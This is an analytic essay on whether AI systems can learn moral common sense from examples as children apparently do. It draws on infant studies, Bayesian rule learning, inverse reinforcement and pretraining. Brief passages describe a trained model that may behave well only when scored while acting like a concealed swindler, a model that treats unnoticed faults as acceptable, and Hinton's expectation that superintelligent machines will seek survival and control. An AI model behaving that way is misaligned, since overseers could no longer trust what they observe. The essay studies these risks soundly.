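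Several other laboratories have failed to get the original result. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice failed to repeat the result of a related study, in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another open a box. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the Helper.

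Exactly half of the infants, 16 out of 32, chose the Helper. This is strong evidence against a large preference for the Helper but weak evidence against a small one. If 75% of such infants preferred the Helper, 16 or fewer out of 32 would choose it about once in 500 tries. If 60% preferred it, this would happen about once in six tries.

ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories, ran a much larger test, which Lucca and colleagues (2025) report in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Across 37 laboratories and hundreds of infants, the results did not support the prediction that infants would prefer the Helper. A preference of 60% would have been hard to miss in a sample that large. But in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of the consortium's first decade, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) say they cannot easily tell whether the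 problem was the supposed preference, the particular procedure, or something else, such as the effects of the pandemic. All 37 laboratories used the same procedure, so if it was a poor one, testing more babies would not have helped.

Hamlin and her colleagues have since reported a positive result with a different scene and measure. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed 11-month-olds recorded puppet shows over Zoom in which a puppet lost its ball and others either gave it back or took it away. The infants looked more at the puppets that always helped than at those that always hindered. Woo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies, in which the preference for prosocial characters remains even when the failed replications are included.

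But the ability they found was fragile. In a second experiment, each inconsistent puppet acted the same way four times and then did the opposite once, and the infants showed a preference in one planned analysis but not in others. When the opposite act came first, they showed no preference. An adult who sees someone help four times and hinder once can still think of that person as fairly helpful. The three experiments tested 141 infants in total, far fewer than the consortium did. Longer looking is also hard to interpret because, as McMillan and colleagues point out, it could mean preference, surprise, interest or confusion.

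The ManyBabies result refutes the idea that infants of this age reliably reach for the Helper in the hill show, but it does not rule out inborn moral tendencies, because an inborn trait can take years to appear, as adult teeth do. A firm preference for helpers would not have established inborn morality either. A ten-month-old has already spent many hours with adults who fetch things for her, and may have learned to like helpful behaviour. She may also just want the more useful puppet, without thinking the other one did anything wrong.

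### The fur coat and the parts list

In his chat with Alexander, Yudkowsky argues for inborn tendencies without relying on evidence about babies. He compares moral upbringing to cold weather, which makes some animals grow a thicker coat. An animal that grows fur only in the cold needs more inborn machinery than one that always grows it, because it must also sense the cold and connect it to fur growth. An observer might overlook this machinery and think the cold supplies most of the information about how to make fur. Another species might not grow a thicker coat in the same winter.

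On this view, a child's upbringing is a real cause of her morality, just as winter is a cause of an animal's thicker coat. Yudkowsky says that children have a "parts list", and that the right experiences lead a child to assemble some of those parts into something like her parents' morality, though not every time. He also makes clear that evolution built in something like an internal language, in which people can write this morality among other things. The same parts could presumably also produce a feud or a caste system.

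Yudkowsky accepts that Alexander's story could be true of some rules. A child might learn never to press a red button and never find out that pressing it is fine if she also presses a blue one. But he thinks stealing and getting caught are quite unlike buttons, because people have inborn equipment for dealing with both.

He gives an evolutionary reason for that equipment to include feelings about particular acts instead of a calculation of what is advantageous. Ancestral animals did not know how eating rotten food affected the number of their descendants, and a mutation that makes rotten food disgusting arises much more easily than one that supplies such knowledge. Similarly, a fruit bat is not clever enough to make good use of an "unless I get caught" clause. He suggests that people may have an imperfect version of that clause, since children test what they can get away with.

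Sympathy could have a similarly simple origin. Suppose an animal already predicts what others of its kind will do by using its own brain to simulate theirs. If it notices what it feels during the simulation, it can work out what others would like, which helps it do favours and earn them in return. With a small addition, it would also feel some of what it imagines them feeling, and so wince when a companion drops a rock on his foot. This is plausible, but Yudkowsky offers no direct evidence that sympathy evolved this way.

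Yudkowsky's historical example is weaker. The Soviet authorities hoped to raise a New Soviet Human through education, and he says they failed because children lacked the instincts the new kind of person would have needed. He treats this as an experiment that refuted the idea that children are born without instincts. One commenter under the dialogue suspected that there had been few serious attempts and that they had been carried out badly. General learning could also explain the failure, because Soviet children saw how their parents and neighbours behaved as well as what their schoolbooks recommended, and a good learner with no instincts might have copied the neighbours.

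### How much fits in 7.5 megabytes

Yudkowsky also estimates how much information the inborn part could contain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits to record, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. He supposes that 90% of this is junk and that a tenth of the remaining 75 megabytes wires the brain. That leaves 7.5 megabytes to wire a brain that, by his figure, has 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells).

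The two percentages are guesses, and he presents them as such. The calculation also assumes that each piece of DNA serves either the brain or the body, although many genes serve both. If 20% of the genome did something useful and 30% of that shaped the brain, the answer would be 45 megabytes. One commenter asked how much the reasoning depended on the figure. It hardly matters to the conclusion that genes cannot list the brain's connections one by one. An estimate of 7.5 megabytes provides one bit for every 1.7 million synapses, and even the entire genome would provide only one for every 17,000 or so. The genes therefore have to specify a way of growing and learning, and the remaining detail has to come from experience.

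There is room for inborn morality. As plain text, 7.5 megabytes is about a dozen novels, and a rule against intentional harm would take a line or two. Connecting such rules to what they are about is harder. A child learns what a brother is, what belongs to him and what counts as taking it, and her genes cannot specify in advance which of her nerve cells will end up representing these things.

Yudkowsky mainly uses the figure to contrast evolution with the training of AI systems. Evolution searched slowly through compact recipes for brains, mostly by reusing existing parts. AI developers use gradient descent, which makes small, repeated adjustments to a system, as in pretraining. He sees no reason why this should produce the same shortcuts, including the one that makes people wince. That is a good reason not to expect human sympathy by default, but it does not rule out that some form of training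 could produce it.

### The dispute over the card task

Yudkowsky's other piece of evidence is the Wason selection task. People see four cards showing 8, 3, red and brown, and are asked which ones they must turn over to check the rule "if a card has an even number on one side, the other side is red". The correct answer is the 8 and the brown card, since only an even number paired with a colour other than red would break the rule. Most people get this wrong. They do much better with the rule "if you are drinking alcohol, you must be over 18" and cards showing a beer, a cola, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby explained this by an inborn ability to detect cheats, and Yudkowsky cites that explanation as the conventional one.

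Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on how the brain produces motives, objected in the comments. He thinks most people have a poor grasp of "if... then" and rely instead on familiarity with the situation. Anyone who hears that a rule concerns alcohol and 16-year-olds can guess what it will be. Cosmides and Tooby had tried to rule out familiarity as the explanation by using rules such as "if a person goes to Boston, he takes the subway", but nobody would guess that rule just from hearing that it concerns Boston and the subway. Byrnes proposed testing a rule about keeping your hand off a hot stove, which is as obvious as the drinking rule but has nothing to do with cheating.

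Another commenter tried this on text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI language model. It failed the standard task in all ten tries and solved the stove version in nine out of ten. The model had no evolved cheat detector, so a learner can evidently show this difference without one. But ten tries at one wording are weak evidence, and the stove version asked only which cards would reveal a hand on a hot stove, which may be easier than testing an abstract rule. The model had also learned from text by people, who may themselves have a cheat detector. Byrnes remains open to the idea that people have one, but he argues that the card task gives little reason to think so, and he seems to be right.

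### Rewards inside the child's head

Byrnes has a different view of what is inborn. He points out that the reward signal is in the child's own head, and that parents influence only some of its inputs. They can withhold dessert now and then, but a child who enjoys defiant thoughts can reward herself for them hundreds of times a day without her parents seeing it.

Byrnes also doubts that a rule learned at five stays fixed. People keep learning, and they behave differently with friends, at work and when visiting home. An adult who had avoided stealing only because she was punished for it as a child should eventually notice that nobody is punishing her any more. If she still doesn't steal, Byrnes would look for something that still makes stealing unpleasant or honesty pleasant to her. This is a serious problem for Alexander's version, in which the child never revises the rule "never steal".

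As further support, Byrnes cites studies of heritability. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he holds that genes significantly predict personality and that ordinary differences in parenting have little effect on it. He also holds that people learn their goals and preferences during their lives. Both claims can be true if genes shape what a person finds rewarding and the person learns those goals and preferences from the rewards.

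To see how much this tells against upbringing, it helps to know what researchers measure. Gamma and Liebrenz, in *Rethinking heritability*, describe heritability in behavioural genetics as the share of a trait's variation in a population that comes from genetic variation. A simple twin study splits the variation into a genetic share *g*, a share *c* from growing up in the same home, and a remainder. Identical twins have the same genes, so the correlation between them should be *g* + *c*. Fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so theirs should be *g*/2 + *c*. With invented correlations of 0.50 and 0.27, *g* comes out at 0.46 and *c* at only 0.04. (This assumes, among other things, that identical twins do not have more similar experiences than fraternal ones.)

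A small *c* means that differences between homes explain little of the difference between people, but we can't infer from it how a child would turn out with no moral upbringing. If every family in a town taught its children equally well not to steal, *c* would be zero for stealing, even if all the children would have stolen without the lessons. Byrnes restricts his claim to the usual range of parenting and leaves aside abuse and neglect.

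Children are also socialised by teachers and friends, who could pass on most of a society's norms even if *c* were small. Personality also differs from moral understanding, since a shy person and a bold one may agree entirely about whose cookie it is. The heritability studies give good reason to doubt that one family's way of punishing has a lasting effect on character, but they provide very little evidence about whether children get their moral understanding from other people.

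### Whether engineers could write the inborn part

If the inborn part is a compact recipe, perhaps people could write one for a machine. Alexander asked why engineers could not study how evolution produced human morality and build AI systems on the same design. Yudkowsky replied that nothing like present methods would work, because gradient descent on an enormous network will not produce an evolved human with 7.5 megabytes of wiring and a childhood.

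Several commenters thought this missed the question. They said engineers would write the recipe into the program, as they already write a network's layout and the conditions for reward, and that nobody was proposing to find it by gradient descent. One commenter added that evolution affects a child's learning only through what she is born with, so a machine with the same starting point and experiences would learn the same things, whether evolution or an engineer had supplied the starting point. This seems correct as far as it goes, but engineers do not yet know what to write because, as Yudkowsky had said earlier, nobody can explain how genes build empathy.

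In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of a series on brain-like AI, Byrnes proposes to reverse-engineer the inborn reactions behind human social behaviour and moral intuitions. He places these reactions mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which in his theory steer the parts of the brain that learn from scratch. An essay in the magazine Asterisk makes a related proposal that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals, each teaching part of it something the animal needs. The essay describes training signals as the ingredient that AI researchers have explored least.

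The work is at an early stage. Byrnes subtitled his 2026 preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* "a sketch", and he has to explain how inborn reactions connect to learned concepts. An inborn reaction to a friend's distress is no use until something links it to what the child has learned about friends and distress.

Copying people faithfully might also be unwise. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes traces compassion and spite to the same circuit and divides the relevant rewards into four streams: Sympathy, Approval, Schadenfreude and Provocation. An engineer would presumably want to leave out some of these rewards, and would have to know what else depended on them.

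The idea reached a wider audience in August 2025, when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, called for AI systems with "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025) reported the speech in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*. Hinton expects superintelligent machines to want to survive and gain control, so he thinks people should stop relying on dominating them. He said, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies" (Fortune, 2025). A baby's control of its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

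Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that this was a simplified version of something he had advocated for years. According to The Decoder, he wants engineers to build systems that can act only to achieve the goals people give them, within fixed guardrails. The guardrails would include empathy and submission to humans, along with many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He compares the guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals.

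Both men want engineers to supply the inborn part, but neither explains in his proposal how to program the hardest piece, empathy. A robot can follow the knife rule if it can detect people, knives and its own arm, but empathy requires it to recognise what matters to someone and give that weight in cases its designers did not foresee. The maternal model is also incomplete, because a mother may be devoted to her own baby and indifferent to all others, whereas moral common sense includes knowing what she owes to other people's children.

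### What is left of the first step

Children clearly learn much of their morality from other people, including what counts as property, when force is acceptable and whom they must obey. The evidence for inborn rules isn't strong enough to show otherwise. The evidence for inborn tendencies is better, though much of it is indirect. Upbringing supplies most of the norms, but it probably works as well as it does because children are already bothered by other people's distress and want their approval.

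Most of the inborn tendencies in these accounts are motives. They help explain why a child cares that her brother is upset. A machine without them might not care, but it might still know that he is upset, and that he is upset because the cookie was his. Sympathy helps a child learn such things by drawing her attention to harm she might otherwise ignore, but a machine might learn them in some other way.

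## Why examples alone do not fix the rule

Whatever a child is born with, she still has to work out from particular cases what the adults around her count as wrong, and a machine has to do the same. The second step of the argument is that the cases alone cannot settle the question, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, a problem called underdetermination.

Even in a toy case, examples can fail to settle the rule. Suppose that when somebody takes something, a child notices only whether the taker asked, whether anyone saw, and whether the thing was food. That makes eight kinds of taking. A rule classifies each kind as either wrong or fine, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. If her parents give verdicts on six of the eight kinds, four rules still fit. The seventh kind is wrong under two of these rules and fine under the other two, and the same is true of the eighth.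 A child who started out treating all 256 rules as equally likely would have learned nothing about the two kinds her parents left out.

Children do judge cases that their examples do not cover, so they must favour some rules over others for reasons that the examples do not supply. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples. A child who expects rules to be simple will try "taking without asking is wrong" before "taking without asking is wrong unless it was food and nobody saw". "Bias" is a neutral term here, since a learner needs some inductive bias to judge any case beyond its examples.

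### Ten punished thefts

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should move a learner from one rule towards another. Let N be "taking without asking is wrong" and C be "taking is bad only if seen". (Alexander's "don't steal if you'll get caught" was a policy for staying out of trouble. C turns it into a belief about what is wrong, so that it competes with N as an answer to the same question.) The rule is then:

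odds of N to C afterwards = odds of N to C before × (probability of the evidence if N is true ÷ probability of the evidence if C is true)

Suppose, for illustration, that the child starts with odds of 1 to 4 on N against C, meaning she thinks C is four times as likely. Her parents then catch and punish her for taking a cookie. Parents punish the thefts they see whether they believe N or C, so the punishment is equally likely either way and the odds stay at 1 to 4. Each further punished theft also multiplies the odds by one, so even a hundred would not change them.

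Even the thefts that Alexander's clumsy child thought were secret don't count against C, because somebody saw them. When she is caught, she learns only that she is worse at hiding than she thought. She may well stop stealing as a result, but she has no more reason than before to think that an unseen theft would be wrong.

Now suppose her mother gets too much change at a shop, notices it in the car park, and walks back to return it, though nobody would have known. If a parent who believes N does this nine times out of ten, and a parent who believes C does it one time in ten, the evidence is nine times as likely under N. Three such observations multiply the odds of N by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, taking them from 1 to 4 to 729 to 4, which is about 182 to 1. The child's confidence in N rises from 20% to more than 99%.

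The ratio of nine may be too high, because the child was in the car park too, and a mother who believed C might return the money because her daughter was watching. If that possibility lowers the ratio to two, the three observations only take the odds to 8 to 4. The calculation also treats the observations as independent, but all three might come from the mother's fondness for one shopkeeper. And the child needs some idea of how honest and dishonest people behave before she can assign any probability to her mother's conduct.

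Even so, a learner can work out the rule from a few well-chosen observations, though not from punishments alone, however many there are. Ordinary family life provides many of these observations, including explanations such as "she was saving it".

### Why narrow rules gain on broad ones

A learner can also draw conclusions from the kinds of example that never appear. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates this with a friend who owns dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one at random and rolls it 12 times, getting a number below six every time. Any of the dice could produce this result, but it would be a strange coincidence with the ten-sided one. Any particular run of 12 such rolls has a probability of (1/6)¹² with the six-sided die and (1/10)¹² with the ten-sided die, so the run is about 460 times as likely with the six-sided die.

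The same reasoning applies to rules. If a rule covers *k* cases and the examples are drawn at random from them, then *n* examples have a likelihood of (1/*k*)ⁿ under that rule, which is known as the size principle. If one rule covers 10 cases and a broader one covers the same 10 plus 30 more, each example that fits both multiplies the odds of the narrower rule by four, so three examples multiply them by 64. One example from the other 30 cases would eliminate the narrower rule.

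Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, use this principle to explain why most people think "don't steal" forbids a boy from taking his sister's cookie but doesn't require him to guard it from his brother. A rule against both stealing and letting others steal would be broader and closer to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. But adults nearly always scold children for something they did. If the broader rule were in force, it would be odd for nobody to complain about thefts a child had failed to prevent. So a child who hears only about acts can reasonably conclude that the rule covers only acts, though nobody has told her so.

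In the experiments, people learned an unfamiliar rule from sample violations and then judged new cases. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, when the samples showed somebody doing something that caused an outcome, people extended the rule to other actions and other outcomes of the same kind. They did not extend it to someone who had failed to prevent the outcome. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single sample violation was enough for people to read the rule this way.

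The size principle alone does not seem to explain this, because a single example gives the narrow rule an advantage of only four to one in the comparison of 10 cases with 40. People probably came to the experiment expecting rules to be about acts. That expectation could be inborn, but Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn it from the many act-based rules they have already met. They use the term "overhypothesis" for this kind of general expectation about rules.

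Ayars and Nichols tested the idea by changing which rules people learned first. In one study, some participants learned three rules against producing an outcome, while others learned three rules that also forbade allowing one. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule forbade allowing the outcome. In another study, learning three of these wider rules shifted people's expectations more than learning one. In the last, participants who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too. So people can learn at least some of their inductive bias from examples of other rules. The studies don't show where the participants' original expectation came from, because they had already learned many rules before taking part.

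Nichols's book extends the approach to the distinction in the trolley cases between intended harm and merely foreseen harm. In May's example, a pupil might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or set off the fire alarm knowing it will make her cry. The harms people intend are a subset of those they foresee, so a rule against intended harm is narrower than a rule against all foreseen harm. A child whose examples are all of intended harm could learn the narrower rule by the size principle, without the inborn rule that Mikhail proposes.

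May thinks that Nichols underrates how many everyday wrongs are failures to act, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. Children learn that these are wrong too, and a good theory has to explain the broad rules as well as the narrow ones. Critics who believe in an inborn moral grammar go further, and doubt that a child could use statistics to extract all the rules about self-defence, duress, negligence and the duty to rescue from the examples around her. The experiments with single invented rules do little to address this doubt.

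The size principle also causes trouble in the cookie case. C covers only the thefts that somebody sees, so it is narrower than N. Suppose that somebody sees half of all thefts, and that the child treats her ten punishments as a random sample of wrong acts. Each punishment then doubles the odds of C over N, so ten of them reduce the odds of N from 1 to 4 to 1 to 4,096. In the earlier calculation the odds did not change, because the child understood that parents cannot punish thefts they do not see, so her sample could not include secret ones. A learner that missed this would conclude with great confidence that secret theft is fine. Anyone who trains a machine by marking down the faults they notice has the same reason to worry that it may infer that the faults they miss are acceptable.

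### Whom a rule covers

In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested whether people follow the size principle when they decide who has to obey a rule. They told 480 adults about an island that had rules and two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and said of each one, "This is against the rule." Participants had to judge whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking the rule too.

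The experimenters varied the size of the group that the four violators came from. If the rule applied to everyone, all four would be very unlikely to come from a group that makes up 20% of the island, but could easily come from one that makes up 80%. Violations confined to the smaller group are therefore stronger evidence that the rule applies only to that group. Partington and colleagues calculated how often a learner with no initial preference between the two readings would extend the rule to the other group.

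| Violators' group as a share of the island | Prediction for an unbiased learner | Adults who extended the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

Adults moved in the predicted direction, but they were much readier than the unbiased learner to apply the rule to everybody. Partington and colleagues interpret this as a prior preference for inclusive rules. If the percentages stand for how confident people were, adults in the 20% condition must have started with odds of more than 200 to 1 in favour of the inclusive rule, while those in the 80% condition needed only a little over 2 to 1. A single prior shared by everyone can't produce both figures, but a mixture of people might, if some were sure from the outset that rules apply to all and others relied on the statistical evidence. The size principle therefore describes part of what adults do, but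 they respond to group size less sharply than the formula requires.

Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children aged five to eight over video calls. Seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to everyone in about a quarter of the usable trials when the violators came from the small group, and in more than half when they came from the large one. Five- and six-year-olds applied it to everyone about 60% of the time in both conditions, though they did somewhat better when asked to state the rule in their own words. Five-year-olds, like the child in Alexander's story, therefore seem to rely less on such statistics and more on a general assumption that rules apply to everyone.

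A learner needs some prior assumption about which rules are likely. Of all the rules that fit the examples, the size principle always gives the highest likelihood to the narrowest, which covers only the examples themselves. Without a prior bias, a child who learned from ten stolen cookies would favor the rule "don't take those ten cookies". A child who concludes that taking crayons is also wrong must already have been inclined towards broader rules.

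### Learning how much other people count

So far the learner has been choosing between rules that classify an act as wrong or permissible. The computer model in *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) instead learns how much weight people give to one another's interests. Children seldom hear anyone state these weights. They see adults make particular choices, which reflect the weights only roughly.

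In the model, each person values an outcome by adding up her own welfare and the welfare of others, with a weight on each:

value = (1 − *g*) × own welfare + *g* × sum of (*a* × the other person's welfare)

Here *g* is how much she cares about others in general, and *a* is how much she cares about a particular person. The model builds each *a* from her relationship to that person, such as whether they are family, belong to her group, have exchanged favours with her, or are just another human being, instead of storing a separate value for everyone she might meet. A learner who works out how much she cares about family can then predict how she will treat a cousin who has just arrived from abroad.

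People in the model tend to choose what they value most, especially when more is at stake. Suppose a woman counts each unit of her brother's welfare as worth 0.6 of her own. If she gives up an afternoon worth 2 units to her, he gains 5, so the net value to her of helping is 0.6 × 5 − 2 = 1. With a moderate setting for noise, the model has her help about 73% of the time. One refusal is therefore weak evidence of how much she values his welfare, and the learner has to combine many choices using Bayes' rule. It also assumes that members of a group resemble one another, so what it learns about one member helps with the rest.

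Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tried this on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups, in which no two observed choices were the same. The learner mostly saw its own family and group, as a child would. It soon estimated their weights well, but its estimates for the other group remained uncertain. The published runs use 500, 1,000 and 2,000 choices, which are few compared with the endless range of situations to which the learned weights apply.

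The model shows that a learner with the right bias can get from scattered cases to general weights, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues are open about how much bias they built in. They specified which kinds of relationship matter and who belongs to whose family, though the learner must infer who has been exchanging favours. They also built in the assumption that people give some weight to the welfare of others. The model covers only trade-offs of welfare, so it cannot represent the idea that the cookie belongs to the sister whether or not she would enjoy it most.

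Inferring what adults value is also different from coming to value it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat the second as a separate process, in which learners move their own weights towards those of the people they care about, and adjust them again when they grow fond of someone their principles had neglected. A machine could do all the inference without this second process.

### Reading values from behaviour

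The model's noise setting assumes that people choose what they value more often than what they don't. If the woman instead wanted her brother to suffer, but tended to pick the option she liked least, her values and her tendency to choose by them would both change sign. The two minus signs cancel in the formula, so she would still help him 73% of the time. Both descriptions give the same probabilities for every choice she could ever make, so no amount of watching her can show which one is correct.

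Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour does not determine an agent's preferences unless the observer assumes something about how the agent errs. Choosing the simplest explanation helps little, because adding two minus signs hardly makes a description longer. Asking the woman is not enough either, because her answer is also behaviour, and it helps only a listener who already assumes that people mostly mean what they say.

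Nobody seriously thinks that this woman hates her brother, and a learner's designers can rule that out. Less extreme misreadings are harder to exclude. Suppose a tired father shouts at his children every evening and regrets it every night. A learner that expected people to make few mistakes would conclude that he values shouting, while one that expected too many might dismiss his real convictions as slips. To learn good values from imperfect people, a machine needs a fairly accurate model of how people fail to act on their values, and it can't get one from their choices alone.

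### Tanks and smiling faces

A machine might avoid this difficulty by learning from people's judgements instead of their conduct. Several researchers have proposed teaching a machine a moral code by having people rate thousands of actions, character traits, laws and institutions for how acceptable they are. The machine would find the pattern behind the ratings and apply it to new cases, much as other programs have learned to tell underwater mines from harmless objects.

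A well-known story illustrates what might go wrong. In the version that Yudkowsky tells in *Magical Categories*, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then correctly classified all of another 100 photographs they had kept back, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance on new pictures. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

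The story may well be untrue. Yudkowsky has seen several versions, sometimes told as fact, but has never found an original source. It is best treated as a parable, though the kind of error it describes is real. The photographs held back for testing came from the same batch as the others, with the same clouds, so they could not expose the mistake. In moral ratings, the tone of the writing might mislead a machine as the weather did in the story. If whoever prepared the cases described the wicked acts indignantly and the innocent ones calmly, a machine could score perfectly by detecting indignation. It would then rate an atrocity as acceptable if the description were written in the flat prose of an official memo.

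*Magical Categories* criticises a 2001 proposal by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard. He suggested that machines could first learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that engineers could then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than any human, and that a molecular picture of a smile would certainly not fool it.

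Yudkowsky answers that the machine can easily see that the molecular face differs from a human one, so it isn't being fooled. But its examples don't determine whether that difference affects what counts as a smile. Suppose they consist of three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. A concept that includes molecular smiley faces fits these labels, and so does one that excludes them. People exclude them because they know what the category is for. To show how little the labels settle, Yudkowsky counts the possibilities for a black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side. There are 2 to the power 65,536 such images, and the number of ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number.

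He thinks the problem is worse for moral concepts, because new technology keeps producing cases that nobody considered when the labels were made. He imagines training a machine on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece and then asking it about Terri Schiavo, an American patient whose family went to court over whether to end her life support. Nobody in ancient Greece kept breathing after losing most of their brain, so the considerations that make her case difficult did not influence the labels, and the machine could not learn them from the pictures however capable it was.

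This argument is convincing for labelled pictures, but it is less clear what follows for machines in general. An ancient Greek raised by excellent parents would also have had nothing in his experience that settled the Schiavo case. He would have had to reason about it and hear what other people thought. Modern Americans did both and still disagreed. The example shows that moral common sense requires more than a boundary drawn around old cases, in people as well as machines.

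A misplaced boundary also does more damage when a machine searches for the highest-scoring plan than when it only checks ordinary plans. Suppose a learned concept of acceptable conduct is wrong about one plan in a million. A machine that does ordinary errands and checks each plan against the concept will almost never encounter the error. A machine that searches a billion plans for the one with the highest score will consider about a thousand misjudged plans, and if some of these score far too high, it will tend to choose one. Hibbard's proposal carries this risk because his machine would try to produce as much as possible of whatever it had learned to classify as happiness.

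### Strict, loose and learned meanings

Some of the difficulty remains even if developers state the rule in words, because the machine still has to interpret them. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that this leaves developers with three bad options, a problem he calls a moral-semantic trilemma.

If developers defined every moral term exactly, a machine with a strict definition of stealing would refuse to give the sister's cookie to a diabetic brother who was about to faint. Arvan's own example comes from the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot pulls a detective out of a car crash and leaves a child behind because the child's chance of survival is slightly lower. Arvan does not think a better principle would solve this problem, because people's understanding of moral terms is not strict.

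Alternatively, developers might let the machine interpret the terms itself. But people disagree about the right interpretation, so the machine would have no agreed standard to meet, and it may choose an interpretation that permits something abhorrent. In the same film, a central computer decides that protecting humanity from harm requires enslaving people.

The remaining option is to let the machine learn the meanings from human behaviour. Arvan expects it to pick up human failings too, including theft and murder, and to magnify them because of its greater abilities. This is a good objection to a machine that copies what people do, but a weaker one if the machine learns from what people say about their actions. Most thieves grow up among people who condemn theft, and they condemn it themselves when they are the victims.

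Arvan believes that people escape the trilemma by imagining different pasts and futures and then repeatedly negotiating what a principle should mean. He expects that machines could do this more reliably than people because they have more processing power. But the same power would help a machine find convenient interpretations, which is why flexible meanings were dangerous to begin with. His solution seems to require a machine that is already disposed to seek fair agreement. It is more promising as an account of how people keep moral terms usable than as a way of first teaching those terms to a machine.

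### How children get past the problem

Underdetermination affects every learner, including children, who still learn moral common sense from examples. So it does not by itself show that machines cannot. The second step of the argument is true, but it counts against machines only when combined with the third, the claim that children have a background that machines lack.

Children's success in learning from examples might depend on inborn traits that they cannot pass on to a machine. When a girl guesses what her mother means by "stealing", their similar brains make the same distinctions seem natural to both of them. Her first guess is therefore often right, and the examples only have to correct it when it is wrong. Her inborn concern for other people probably helps too. A machine predisposed to quite different distinctions could fit every example and still get the next case wrong.

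But some of the useful bias can be learned. Participants in Ayars and Nichols's studies changed their expectations about new rules after seeing only three others. Pretraining could shape a language model's expectations in a similar way, using vast amounts of text. Yudkowsky's imaginary classifier has only a handful of labels from which to learn what a smile is, whereas a pretrained model has already processed many sentences about why people smile and why it matters to them. Those sentences rule out many of the concepts that would fit the labels alone.

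In terms of the cookie calculation, pretraining changes the odds before the first punishment. Human writing is full of evidence that separates N from C, such as stories about people who hand in lost wallets, or characters whose undiscovered thefts torment them for years. The word "steal" also applies whether or not anybody is looking. A model that has learned to predict such text might begin fine-tuning with odds strongly in favour of N as a description of what people count as wrong. It could still favour N after ten punished thefts, even though the thefts themselves would not change the odds.

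The same writing contains plenty of swindlers, and a model must be able to predict their words too. An honest character and a careful swindler would both behave honestly in front of a scorer, so rewarding that behaviour fits both about equally well. The earlier ambiguity can then return, because it may be unclear which character the training has strengthened. Experiments on what models learn from such training bear directly on this question. Researchers can separately test how well models judge moral cases after pretraining, without settling where the bias came from.

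May suggests that AI systems could help test Nichols's theory of how children learn moral rules. If they failed to learn the rules under the conditions in which children do, he writes, that might be evidence against the theory. Language models do not provide this test, because they get far more text than any child hears and do not grow up with people they could wrong, such as a sister whose cookie they might take. Their successes and failures therefore reveal little about what a five-year-old could infer from the few examples she gets.

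## Whether human text can stand in for an upbringing

According to the third step of the argument, a child has a background that determines which rule it learns from a punishment, and a machine has none. That claim was safe for a chess program, but it is harder to defend for a language model, which is pretrained on a very large amount of human writing, and people often write about right and wrong.

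An upbringing gives a child evidence about what others count as wrong. It also gives her a stake in the matter, since she owns things she would hate to lose and loves people who might stop trusting her. The evidence can be useful without the stake. A judge who has never been burgled can tell burglary from borrowing, because he has heard and read a great deal about both. If only verdicts matter, a machine may need only the evidence. (Whether it can say why an act is wrong, or how wrong, takes separate tests.)

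### What a reader can pick up

People write a lot about everyday wrongs, though rarely about a five-year-old stealing a cookie. They complain to advice columns about flatmates who eat their food, and write novels in which a boy lets his brother take the blame. A mother asks an internet forum whether to make her son apologise, and strangers argue about it. Such writing often gives the reason for a verdict and sometimes what would have changed it, as when someone whose food was eaten adds that she would have said yes if anybody had asked. It also covers a wider range of perspectives than a child usually gets from a few households and a school, including thieves' memoirs as well as their victims' complaints.

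A model needs some moral common sense to predict the next word well. After "he had read her diary", an angry reply is more likely than a grateful one, unless she had asked him to read it. A model that predicts the reply correctly in both cases has learned that permission matters, though it may lack other parts of moral common sense.

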